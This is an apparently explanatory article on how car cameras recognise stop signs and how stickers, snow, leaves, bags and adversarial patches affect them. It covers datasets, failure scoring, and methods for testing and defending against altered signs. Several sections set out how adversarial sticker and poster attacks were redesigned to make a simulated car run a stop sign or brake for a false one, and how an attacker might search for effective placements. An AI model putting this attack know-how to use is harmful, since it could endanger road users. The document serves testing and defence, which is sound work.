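# Stop-sign recognition when the sign is altered: stickers, covering and bags, and how to test and defend against them

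## How a car's camera recognises a stop sign, and how a sign can be altered

Traffic sign recognition is the task of finding road signs in camera images and working out what they mean. Cars use it to show the driver the current speed limit or to brake for a stop sign, and driverless cars use it to obey signs. The technology is common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that thirteen of the brands use a windscreen camera to recognise signs.

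A new stop sign is a red octagon with four white letters. On the street it collects snow, leaves, dirt, graffiti and stickers, and road crews sometimes cover it with a bag. A driver can often still recognise the sign, but a camera system may not. What the car does then depends on how its other systems use the camera's result.

### From camera frame to brake

A car's camera must recognise a stop sign while it is still small in the image. In Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset*, recorded in Sweden with a 1.3-megapixel dashboard camera, a sign 90 cm wide is about 50 pixels wide at a distance of 30 metres. US stop signs measure 24, 36 or 48 inches depending on the road, according to *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for attacks with printed patches, and 36 inches is about 90 cm. Doubling the distance halves the sign's width in pixels. A car that brakes at 3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary,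 needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 82 metres from 80 km/h. At 82 metres, the 90 cm sign is only about 18 pixels wide on that camera. A higher-resolution camera helps, but the system must still recognise the sign before the car is within its braking distance to make a normal stop.

In each frame, the system has to find the sign (detection) and name it (classification). Older designs used a separate program for each step. Current systems mostly use one neural network for both, and Wang and colleagues sort these networks into two families. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and labels in a single pass and are fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object, then label each region. They are slower but have a reputation for better accuracy.

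A detection in a single frame is weak evidence of a sign. *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance Systems* (Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund, 2012), an early survey, describes the simplest remedy, which is to accept a candidate only after it has appeared in several consecutive frames, because a candidate that appears once is usually noise. A Kalman filter improves on this by using the sign's earlier positions to predict where it should appear next. The system can then discard a detection that lies far from the prediction. If a lorry blocks the view for half a second, the system can use the prediction to keep track of the sign, so it doesn't count the sign as a new one when it reappears.

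Tracking of this kind typically discards a detection within three seconds. Wang and colleagues found a longer-lasting form in production cars, which they call spatial memorization, or more plainly, sign memory. After detecting a sign, the system stores its type and position until the car has passed that position, however long this takes. A single brief detection can therefore last for the whole approach, which makes a sign harder to hide than frame-by-frame scores suggest.

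To store a sign's position, the system must turn a box in an image into a place on the road. Manufacturers don't publish how they do this, but *Object Tracking and Geo-localization from Street Images* (Wilson, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2021) describes one method, built for mapping signs and not for driving. A detector estimates how many metres ahead and to the side the sign stands. The software rotates that offset by the camera's compass heading and adds it to the car's GPS position. A second network scores how likely two detections in different frames are to show the same sign, and a matching algorithm pairs them up. A weighted average of the matched detections gives the sign's position.

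In the last stage, the planner uses the sign and its position to calculate where the car must stop, and begins to slow the car down. With Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, the display shows a red line where the car will stop, according to the Model X manual. Some newer driving systems use a single network to turn images into steering and braking, which makes it harder for a tester to find the stage that failed.

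### Classifier and detector

Authors use "traffic sign recognition" to mean two different things, which causes some confusion. Møgelmose and colleagues use it for the entire chain. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, uses it only for labelling images that each show a single sign, and contrasts this with detection, which locates every sign in a scene and names it. A result for one can be very weak evidence about the other.

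A classifier takes an image that someone has already cropped to the sign and assigns one label to it. For a stop sign its output might be: stop 0.96, yield 0.03, everything else 0.01. A detector takes the whole camera frame. Its output might be: stop sign, confidence 0.93, box from pixel (812, 240) to pixel (862, 290). (Both sets of numbers are invented for illustration.)

The usual classifier spreads its score over a fixed list of signs, so it always outputs one of them, even for a crop of a brick wall. It can mistake a stop sign for another sign, but it always returns some sign. A detector can miss a stop sign entirely, because the software drops any box whose confidence falls below a threshold and then outputs nothing for that part of the frame. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*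 (Teli and Oh, 2021) sets it at 0.7. With a lower threshold, the same detector would miss fewer signs and report more false ones.

A car needs to find a sign before it can identify it, so a classifier alone would be useless on the road, as Møgelmose and colleagues remark. Researchers still attack classifiers on their own because these models are small and quick to train. These experiments assume that an earlier stage has found the altered sign and cropped it properly.

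### The datasets behind the results

Most published results come from models trained on one of four image collections, and a model can output only the labels in its collection.

UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* contains 7,855 labelled signs of 47 US types on 6,610 video frames. Møgelmose and colleagues assembled it because they found a lack of public databases of US signs. Some frames are in greyscale, the smallest signs are 6 by 6 pixels, and the labels record whether a sign is covered but not how much. Classifier studies tend to use only part of the dataset. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021), following earlier work, kept 16 sign types, resized every crop to 32 by 32 pixels and tested on 40 stop signs, so each image accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the score.

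The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is larger. Ruhr University Bochum's *GTSRB Dataset* has more than 50,000 images in more than 40 classes, and each image is a crop with one sign in it. In the training part, each physical sign appears in 30 images, so the images vary much less than they would if each showed a different sign. The dataset has no full scenes, so it cannot be used to train or test a detector, and it has no video, so it is of little use for tracking.

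COCO is a general collection of everyday photographs. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 images, using Flickr to get natural scenes. The published version has 80 classes, and "stop sign" is the only traffic sign among them, according to the class list in *COCO Dataset* by Ultralytics, a company that publishes YOLO detectors. Teli and Oh count only 1,734 training samples for "stop sign", against 64,115 for "person". Attack researchers often choose the stop sign for practical reasons. *ShapeShifter* (2018), an attack on a COCO detector, used it because it matters for self-driving cars and its flat face is easy to print on paper. A COCO detector has no label for a speed limit sign, so it can't mistake a stop sign for one. It can only detect the stop sign, miss it, or label it as another class, such as a kite or a frisbee.

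The ARTS dataset comes closest to a driver's view. Wilson and colleagues' version has 25,544 images of US roads with 47,589 labelled signs in 199 classes, each with GPS coordinates. The camera car stored about one image a second, roughly 8 metres apart, which is far less often than a car's recognition system receives images. The annotators labelled readable signs and decided for themselves whether to label signs half hidden by a tree, so some difficult cases are missing.

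None of the four collections has labels for stickers, snow or bags. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with a separate test on signs in poor visibility. It merges LISA, GTSRB, ARTS and many other sources into more than a million images, including artificially varied copies, in 454 categories. These images are also cropped signs, so they are useful for classifiers but can't show whether a detector would have found the sign.

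### Ways to alter a sign

Alterations can be classified separately by their cause and by their effect on the recognition system. The cause can be an accident (including weather, plants and wear), vandalism, road works or an attack. The system can then miss a real sign, misread it, or report a sign that isn't there.

| Cause | Sign hidden | Sign misread | Sign invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident | Snow or leaves over the face | Faded colour, dirt, a bent post | A billboard or yard-sale notice that resembles a sign |
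| Vandalism | Paint over the whole face | Graffiti or ordinary stickers across the letters | A stolen sign that someone puts up elsewhere |
| Road works | A bag over a sign that is out of force | A temporary plate across part of the face | A spare sign left facing traffic |
| Attack | Hiding attack | Misclassification attack | Appearing attack |

The boundaries between the columns are loose, because the effect depends on the model as well as on the sign. The same graffiti may make a classifier label the sign "yield" and make a detector miss it entirely. Everyday objects also cause accidental false detections. Wilson and colleagues note that business signs, hand-made notices and car licence plates all tend to fool detectors.

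Occlusion means that something covers part or all of the sign, with no intent to deceive. An adversarial sticker also covers part of the sign, but someone has computed its pattern to make a model make a mistake while people still read the sign correctly. The two can be hard to tell apart by appearance. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) made their black and white stickers look like graffiti, reasoning that people expect graffiti on a sign and ignore it.

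The evidence needed to judge a system depends on what altered the sign. Snow and leaves fall without regard to the model, so a large enough sample of snowy signs gives a fair estimate of how often the system fails on them. An attacker searches for a pattern that makes the system fail, however rare such patterns are, so the average failure rate with random stickers is a very poor guide to whether the attacker will succeed. Road crews bag a sign because they want drivers to disregard it, so a system that doesn't detect a bagged sign may be behaving correctly.

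### What the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its internal parameters. In the simplest version, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an image x for which f(x + δ) = y*, where f is the model and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. Knowing the parameters makes this an ordinary optimisation problem. The attacker can calculate which colour change to each pixel of the sticker moves the output towards y*, change the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat.

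A transfer attack does not require access to the target model. The attacker runs the same calculation on a substitute, such as a public YOLO model trained on COCO, and prints the result. The printed pattern can also fool the unknown model in the car, because networks that learn the same task from similar images often share weaknesses, but success is not guaranteed.

On a commercial car, the attacker normally has only the second option. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because the popular systems are closed to the public and there is no effective general method for reverse-engineering them. Eykholt and colleagues, however, argued in 2017 that an attacker could closely approximate a car's model through model extraction, which means feeding a system many inputs and training a copy on its outputs. Wang and colleagues seem to have the better case for production cars, because extraction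 needs many detailed outputs and a closed system shows the owner only a dashboard icon. In the cars they examined, that icon doesn't even follow the detections frame by frame. An employee or a leak could still supply the model, though, and anyone who can rent the right car can try printed stickers on it until one works.

White-box experiments are still useful to a manufacturer, who has the model and can find out how bad the worst case is. They are much weaker evidence of what someone with a printer but no access to the model can do.

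### Who acts on the sign

The same missed stop sign can be a trifle or a collision, depending on who or what was supposed to react to it.

Recognition errors matter least in a system that only displays the sign, because the driver does the stopping and looks at the same road as the camera. A false icon is mostly a nuisance, and a missing one does no harm as long as the driver is watching. Møgelmose and colleagues go further and treat the driver as part of the system, which then has to point out only the signs the driver has missed. The danger is that a driver who has come to rely on the icon may take its absence to mean there is no sign.

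Driver assistance that brakes for stop signs relies more on the camera but leaves the driver responsible. Tesla's function combines the forward cameras with GPS and map data, stops the car at a stop sign and waits until the driver presses the accelerator. If no red line appears on the display, the car does not slow down, and the driver has to notice this in time. According to the manual, even the most recent maps lack some stop signs, so the function relies heavily on the cameras and may ignore an intersection hidden by a tree or a large vehicle. The manual also says the car may or may not stop for temporary stop signs, such as those at construction sites. The system can also detect a sign that isn't there and slow the car unexpectedly in front of following traffic.

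In a driverless car such as a robotaxi, nobody on board is watching for the sign. Møgelmose and colleagues wrote in 2012 that an autonomous car has to detect and process every sign, whereas an assistance system can leave most of them to the driver. If the camera in a driverless car misses a stop sign, the car will not make the required stop unless something else in the vehicle compensates, such as a map prior (a stored record that a sign stands at that place) or a planner that slows the car when it detects crossing traffic.

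## Deciding what counts as a failure: from missed frames to a missed stop

Researchers usually film the altered stop sign, run a detector on every frame and report the frame-level success rate, which is the share of frames in which the attack worked. A car approaching at 35 mph with a camera that takes 20 frames a second captures nearly 60 frames over the last 45 metres, but it has to stop only once. At a frame-level success rate of 50%, the car might always stop or never stop, depending on which half of the frames the attack works in.

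For a car that brakes on its own, a sensible criterion is whether it stops at or before the stop line without braking harder than normal. Each approach to the sign then counts as one trial, and the result to report is the system-level success rate, the share of approaches in which the attack defeats the whole system. If the system only displays signs, an approach fails when the icon doesn't appear in time for the driver to brake. In tests with a false sign, an approach fails when the car brakes or shows the icon where there is no real stop sign.

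### How early the car has to know

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. US road designers assume a rate of 3.4 m/s² (11.2 ft/s²), which about 90% of drivers exceed, according to TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance*, a page of the Texas road design manual. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), the braking distance is 15.6² / (2 × 3.4), or about 36 metres. The manual adds 39 metres for a driver's reaction time of 2.5 seconds. A computer reacts faster, but it still has to confirm the sign over several frames and plan the stop, and each tenth of a second adds 1.6 metres at this speed.

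Many tests of altered signs cover only the last 30 metres before the sign. A car that approaches at 35 mph and brakes at 3.4 m/s² would have to start braking before such a test begins. At that braking rate, 30 metres is enough to stop only from speeds below about 32 mph.

The answer depends on the braking rate. Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, propose 15 ft/s² (4.6 m/s²) for low-speed urban roads, which shortens the braking distance at 35 mph to 27 metres. But they took this figure from drivers in crashes and near-crashes, and a routine stop at a sign shouldn't need emergency braking.

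A supervising driver may not have time to take over and stop the car in time. FHWA, the US highway agency, puts normal reaction times at about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. Suppose the driver notices the problem only when the car has 36 metres left and isn't slowing down. After 0.75 seconds, the car has 24 metres left and can still stop by braking at 5 m/s². After 1.5 seconds, it has 12.5 metres left and would have to brake at almost 10 m/s², roughly the limit of good tyres on a dry road.

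### Putting the attacks into a simulated car

Until 2023, studies of hiding attacks generally measured only the detector's output. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, connected that output to a simulated car. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks on detectors: RP2 (the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers) and the later SIB and FTE. They filmed each sign at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often YOLO v2, v3, v5 or Faster R-CNN detected it in each of nine distance ranges.

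They then ran a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's braking changes what its camera sees next. In each frame, the software took the sign's true position from the simulator and randomly dropped it at the miss rate measured for that distance. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line. They did ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

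None of the older attacks caused a violation in any setting where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign. Their frame-level success rates were 71.2% for RP2 on YOLO v2, 53.1% for SIB and 53.3% for FTE on YOLO v3, 41.0% for FTE on YOLO v5, and 5.2% for SIB on Faster R-CNN. The attacks mostly worked at long range, and the tracker picked up the sign before the car had to brake. With SIB, for example, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph.

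The 71.2% for RP2 is misleading for another reason. YOLO v2 didn't detect even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, so five of the nine ranges counted as almost complete successes for the stickers. The unaltered sign's miss rate, averaged in the same way, was 66.4%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the stickered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

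The finding of no violations is also less general than it looks. The simulated car's braking distances correspond to a deceleration of about 6 m/s², which is very hard braking. When Wang, Luo and colleagues reduced this to 3.4 m/s² for FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. The simulation also drops each frame independently, whereas real misses tend to be consecutive, and consecutive misses make a tracker delete a sign. Finally, zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

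### What the closed-loop study changed in the attacks

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to cause a missed stop, in a method they call SysAdv. An attacker computes a pattern by testing it on simulated signs of many sizes. Earlier attacks drew those sizes evenly from a range, but a camera approaching a sign at constant speed records more frames at small sizes. A sign of width L at distance D appears with size s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length, so the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². SysAdv draws its sizes in this proportion.

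It also leaves out distances that can't affect the stop, either because the car is already within its minimum braking distance of the sign or because the detector rarely or never finds even the clean sign from that far away.

With both the new size distribution and the restricted distances, RP2 on YOLO v2 caused violations in every run at 25 mph. FTE on YOLO v3 caused violations in 40% of runs at 25 mph and 100% at 30 mph. On YOLO v5, its violation rates were 10%, 80% and 100% at the three speeds, although reaching 10% required an extra term to smooth the pattern. The average across these cases was about 70%, compared with 20% for the new size distribution alone and 28% for the restricted distances alone.

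The redesigned FTE prevented YOLO v5 from detecting the stop sign in 62.3% of frames overall, a lower rate than the original RP2 achieved on YOLO v2, yet the car ran the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph. The attack's success rate had improved between 20 and 35 metres, just before the braking point.

This result is now historical, as the attacks were white-box and the detectors are old, and the paper leaves open whether the attacks would work on a real car. Its way of counting failures is still useful, especially for driving systems built as a single network, which may have no separate sign detector to score. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, counts the stop signs and red lights that the car runs, as well as collisions.

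### Scoring a system with sign memory

The tracker in the 2023 simulation deletes a sign after a set number of missed frames, but sign memory does not. Wang, Xie and colleagues found sign memory in three of the four production cars they tested, so they proposed two system-level scores that account for it and can be calculated from ordinary frame-level measurements.

Let d be the distance over which the system can detect the unaltered sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest detection time that is enough to store the sign. In time t the car covers vt metres, so the approach contains

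m = d / (vt)

memory segments, each of which gives the system one opportunity to store the sign. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them, because a single stored detection defeats it. If the attack succeeds in each segment with probability x, independently of the others, it hides the sign for the whole approach with probability x^m. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. It fails if it loses every segment, which has probability (1 − x)^m, so its success rate is 1 − (1 − x)^m.

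If x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds in 0.5⁵ of approaches, or about 3%, and the appearing attack in about 97%. A frame-level score would be 50% for both.

The number of segments depends strongly on the memory time, as these values for a 30-metre detection distance show:

| Speed | Memory time t | Segments m | Hiding, x = 0.9 | Appearing, x = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph | 1 s | 2.7 | 75% | 25% |
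| 35 mph | 1 s | 1.9 | 82% | 18% |
| 25 mph | 0.25 s | 10.7 | 32% | 68% |
| 35 mph | 0.25 s | 7.7 | 45% | 55% |

At higher speeds, the system has fewer chances to detect a sign, which makes hiding attacks easier and appearing attacks harder. Storing signs more quickly makes real signs harder to hide but also makes false ones easier to plant.

Attacks rarely work equally well at every distance. Suppose a test divides d into n equal ranges and measures success rates f₁ to fₙ. Each range contains m/n = d/(nvt) memory segments, and the scores become:

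Hiding = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

Appearing = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

A single range with a rate of 0% makes the hiding score zero, and a single range with a rate of 100% makes the appearing score 100%. Ranges where the detector would miss even the clean sign have f = 1 for a hiding attack, so they don't change the product and can't inflate the score as they did for RP2.

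### Is appearing always easier than hiding?

Wang, Xie and colleagues state a theorem that if a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same success rate in every range, the appearing score is never lower than the hiding score. It holds in every realistic case, but the printed proof doesn't establish it in general.

The proof expands the appearing score into a sum over every combination of ranges in which the attack could succeed. This requires the success and failure terms for each range to add up to 1. They do when the exponent d/(nvt) is 1, because f + (1 − f) = 1. With an exponent of 2 and f = 0.5, they add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the expansion no longer equals the score.

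A different argument proves the theorem for every m ≥ 1. Let G be the geometric mean of the rates f₁ to fₙ, and H the geometric mean of their complements, 1 − f₁ to 1 − fₙ. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, and the average rate and average complement add up to 1, so G + H ≤ 1. Since G and H lie between 0 and 1, raising them to a power m ≥ 1 can't increase them, so G^m + H^m ≤ 1. The hiding score is G^m and the appearing score is 1 − H^m, so the hiding score can't exceed the appearing score, which proves the theorem.

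It can fail when m < 1. With x = 0.5 and m = 0.5, for example, hiding scores 71% and appearing scores 29%. But when m < 1, the car crosses the whole detection distance in less than the memory time, so the system could hardly store even an unaltered sign.

The theorem compares attacks with equal rates, which real attacks don't have. In white-box tests, the hiding version of SIB had about three times the frame-level success rate of the appearing version, but its system-level score was lower, at 45.1% compared with 87.6%. Frame-level rates can also exaggerate the benefit of improving an appearing attack. In one comparison by Wang, Xie and colleagues, an extra design feature raised the average frame-level rate from under 70% to over 80%, but the system-level score only rose from 98.2% to 100%.

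Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, apply the same reasoning to a newer appearing attack, a poster that resembles an advertisement or graffiti. At night, detectors reported it as a stop sign in 47.8% of frames, which the paper counts as 100% success at the system level because of sign memory. The average alone doesn't justify that figure, since equal rates in every segment would give system-level success of 73% for m = 2 and 96% for m = 5. The claim holds only if the poster works almost perfectly over some part of the approach, which is plausible because its night-time losses were greatest at long range. The team's end-to-end trials are more direct evidence, as the poster always caused an unnecessary emergency stop and the older attacks never did.

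### When one frame resembles the next

Both scores assume that success in one memory segment is independent of success in the next. This is doubtful, because the same print, sunlight and camera are present throughout an approach. If glare makes a sticker work at 25 metres, the glare will probably help it at 20 metres too.

Suppose a sticker succeeds in 90% of segments on sunny days and 10% on cloudy days, and half the days are sunny. The average is 50%, so with m = 5 the independent formula gives a 3% success rate for hiding. The true rate is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.1⁵, or about 30%. For an appearing attack with the same segment rates, the formula gives 97%, but the true rate is about 70%. When segments are correlated in this way, the formula therefore underestimates the success of hiding attacks and overestimates that of appearing attacks. Such correlation moves both scores towards the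 plain average, and both would equal x if every segment in an approach had the same outcome.

The formula also uses a frame-level rate as the chance of success over a whole segment. At 20 frames a second, the two are the same if t is 0.05 seconds, because the segment is then a single frame, but a one-second segment has 20 frames. If a system had to detect a sign in 20 frames in a row before storing it, it would almost never store one that an attack hid in a random half of the frames, so hiding the sign would be far easier than the score suggests. Manufacturers don't publish the rule their systems use to decide when to store a sign.

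### The older attacks, scored again

Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated the results of the three hiding attacks using measurements from 0 to 30 metres. They averaged the hiding score over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memory times from 0.05 to 1 second. The white-box results for the three attacks are for YOLO v2, v3 and v5 respectively, and the transfer results are averages over six other detectors.

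| Attack | White-box, frame level | White-box, system level | Transfer, frame level | Transfer, system level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The average for transfer attacks falls from 39.1% to 12.6%. In the white-box tests, RP2 and FTE lose most of their apparent success because each hardly works at one range. RP2 hides the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and FTE hides it in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. SIB never falls below 56.6%.

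Oddly, RP2 and FTE score higher as transfer attacks than on the models they were designed for, probably because of the averaging over six detectors. If a pattern fools one or two detectors at almost every distance and hardly affects the others, the average score can be much higher than expected from the average frame-level rates.

These percentages help compare attacks, but they don't predict how often a particular car would miss a sign. At 35 mph, the formula with SIB's white-box rates gives 74% if the system needs a second to store a sign and 5% if it needs a tenth of a second. The published 45.1% is an average over memory times that differ by a factor of 20, and no actual system has all of them.

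### Detections that come too late

The hiding score can also overlook a missed stop, because it counts an attack as failed if the sign is detected at any distance, even a few metres away. That rule suits a system that only displays the sign, and it matches how Wang, Xie and colleagues judged production cars. They counted an attack as failed if the stop sign appeared on the display before the car passed the real one. The rule is too lenient for a system that has to brake, because the car may detect the sign too late to stop.

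The redesigned FTE pattern never hid the sign from YOLO v5 between 5 and 10 metres, so its hiding score for the whole approach is zero. In the simulator, the car still ran the sign in all ten runs at 35 mph, because it needed about 20 metres to stop and the pattern hid the sign almost perfectly until the car was that close.

A better score for braking would be the product of only the rates between the detection limit and the point where the car must begin to brake. For the same pattern, the rates between 45 and 20 metres give a score of 98% with a memory time of one second and 91% with a quarter of a second, much closer to what the simulated car did.

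At a normal deceleration of 3.4 m/s², a car travelling at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop. YOLO v5 detected the unaltered sign in only 25.3% of frames between 35 and 40 metres away, and in none beyond 40 metres. A test at this speed therefore has to begin with an unaltered sign, because the car may be unable to stop normally even without a sticker.

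## Testing with partly covered signs: snow, leaves, dirt and graffiti

A test with partly covered signs needs the clean sign's detection rate as a baseline. The tester can then cover more of the sign in steps and record how much is covered when detection fails.

### What is left of the sign at 40 metres

A 30-inch stop sign is 0.76 metres wide. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the formula s = fL/D gives an image width of 2,000 × 0.76 / 40 = 38 pixels at 40 metres, slightly before a car travelling at 35 mph has to start braking. An octagon fills about 83% of the square around it, so the sign's face covers about 1,200 pixels. The letters are a third as tall as the sign, or nearly 13 pixels, and their strokes are about two pixels wide.

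Covering half of the face leaves about 600 pixels. What they show depends on which half is gone:

| Covered half | What remains |
| --- | --- |
| Bottom | A strip 38 pixels wide and 19 high, with the upper outline and the top 6 pixels of the letters |
| Top | A strip of the same size, with the lower outline and the bottom 6 pixels of the letters |
| Left | A strip 19 pixels wide, with the right-hand outline and the letters "OP" |
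| Middle (a round patch) | The whole outline and a rim about 5 pixels wide, with almost no lettering |

A clean sign also shows about 600 pixels at 57 metres. In general, a sign at distance D with a share c of its face covered shows as many pixels as a clean sign at D/√(1 − c). If a detector finds clean signs at 57 metres but misses half-covered ones at 40 metres, a lack of pixels isn't the problem, so the covering must be hiding something the detector needs.

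Many systems also shrink the frame before they search it. If the software reduces a 1,920-pixel-wide frame to 640 pixels, a common input size for YOLO, the 38-pixel sign becomes 13 pixels wide and its uncovered half has fewer than 70 pixels.

Even ordinary signs are harder to detect when they appear small in the image. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that the chip company Qualcomm built and tested on its own road recordings. The camera-only version had an average precision of 0.46 for signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 0.77 for signs between 32 and 96 pixels. Average precision runs from 0 to 1, and missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes lower it. The sign in the example is smaller than 32 by 32 pixels beyond about 47 metres.

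### Setting up the test

The tester varies the share of the sign's face that is covered, the position of the covering, its material and the distance to the sign. Ideally, the tester plots the detection rate against each of these while holding the other three fixed. Six shares, five positions, four materials and six distances already make 720 combinations, so most tests will have to use edited images, with a smaller selection repeated on real signs.

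It's best to set how much of the sign is covered in advance, because this is hard to judge by eye. Lazar and colleagues trained models to sort signs into five levels of occlusion, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. Their best model recognised 92% of covered signs as covered, but correctly identified only 36% of those labelled 75% covered. They attributed this partly to the subjective labels. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) reports a similar problem in research on pedestrians, and measures seven detectors at occlusion levels from 0% to 99%.

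*BlobBoards* (2026), a paper on printed markers for cameras, has a good method for simulating snow, dirt or anything else stuck to the face of a sign. It draws the covering in the marker's own coordinates, then warps it into the image to match the marker's position and angle, so the covering hides the same fraction of the marker at every distance.

This doesn't work for foliage, which usually hangs some way in front of the sign. Suppose the sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, and a branch 30 cm wide hangs 5 metres in front of it. If the branch hides the middle of the sign from 40 metres away, it covers about 45% of the sign's width. From 20 metres, it covers only about a tenth because the camera's line of sight has changed. Snow stays in place for the whole approach, so it tends to cause consecutive misses. With a branch, the system may eventually get a clear view, but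 a car at 35 mph that first detects the sign at 20 metres is too close to stop normally.

Position needs its own variable because equal areas aren't equally harmful. *Traffic Sign Timely Visual Recognizability Evaluation Based on 3D Measurable Point Clouds* (2017) combines area and position in one score:

E = αc + β(1 − r)c

Here c is the share of the sign that is covered, r is the distance from the sign's centre to the covering's centre as a fraction of the distance from the sign's centre to its farthest corner, and α and β are weights. With both weights at 0.5, a covering over 20% of the sign scores 0.20 if it is centred on the sign and 0.15 if its centre is halfway to a corner. The formula estimates visibility for human drivers and assumes that the sign's centre matters most, which a tester shouldn't assume for a camera system.

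The covering material determines which colours and edges the camera records. White snow can blend into the white letters, whereas a black rectangle adds strong edges. Fading weakens the red without covering any of the sign. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) has a graded list of simulated damage that testers could adapt, from mild desaturation for sun-bleached signs to graffiti and cracked lettering.

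Maintenance records help show which kinds of damage occur. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) uses 970 pairs of sign photos from National Highways, which runs England's main roads. Only 20 pairs are labelled as showing a vandalised sign face, and 184 as showing a detached or insecure one. None of the nine labels is for snow or foliage, so a tester would need another source for those. IceVisionSet, a sign dataset mentioned in *Recognition of Russian traffic signs in winter conditions* (2019), is a possible starting point for winter roads.

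The number of different signs also matters. If a system passes 300 independently chosen snowy signs without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. Three hundred frames of the same snowy sign are much weaker evidence.

### Random placement and worst placement

For each fraction of the sign covered, a tester should report the average detection rate over random positions of the covering and the lowest detection rate found at any position. The average estimates the risk from accidental covering, and the lowest rate estimates the risk from someone who chooses where to put the snow.

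Let p be the probability that a covering of a given size, placed at random on the sign, makes the system miss it. An attacker who tries n independent random positions finds at least one that works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the system misses one in a hundred randomly covered signs, but an attacker who makes 300 tries has a 95% chance of success. If p is 30%, nine tries give the attacker at least a 95% chance, and ordinary snowfall is also a serious problem.

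Etim (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photos of signs to find where a single leaf would most mislead LISA-CNN, a small classifier trained on the LISA dataset. The search covered a grid of positions, eight rotations and patch sizes from 10% to 50% of the sign's area. The maple leaf made LISA-CNN classify the stop sign as a pedestrian crossing sign, with 59% confidence. The oak and poplar leaves never changed the stop sign's label.

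Snow was more effective in Etim (2025), *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*. The classifier, LISA-CNN, recognised a clean stop sign from Google Street View with 85% confidence. For each of nine computer-generated snow patches, a search found a position that made the classifier output a different sign, which was a 25 mph speed limit in five cases. A search took about an hour and a half, but narrowing the search area after the first success cut most later searches to about 13 minutes.

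These experiments show that a bad position can exist, but not how common bad positions are. Both studies report only the best position found for each patch, so p remains unknown. The snow study also doesn't report how much of the sign was covered. Each study used one image of a stop sign, already cropped for the classifier, and neither tested a sign with real snow or leaves on it.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) applies the same idea to damage. It trains an image generator on 4,529 pictures of signs, about half of them damaged, then searches the kinds of damage the generator can produce for one that makes a classifier fail. The result should look more like real wear than a pasted patch does, but the search doesn't estimate how often such wear occurs.

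### Results on covered signs

The highest published accuracy for real covered signs is 99%, with several limitations. The figure comes from *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues, 2025). Volunteers took 5,746 photos of signs in city streets, some fully visible and others partly behind branches, billboards or other objects. The team trained several models on 12 types of sign, which didn't include the stop sign, and added some images from another public dataset.

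| Model | Training images | Accuracy on covered signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO11x | Fully visible signs | 64% |
| EfficientNetB0 | Fully visible signs | 56% |
| ResNet | Fully visible signs | 52% |
| YOLO11x and the team's own network | Signs with simulated coverings | 55–82% |
| The team's own network | Real visible and covered signs | 96% |
| VGG16 | Real visible and covered signs | 99% |

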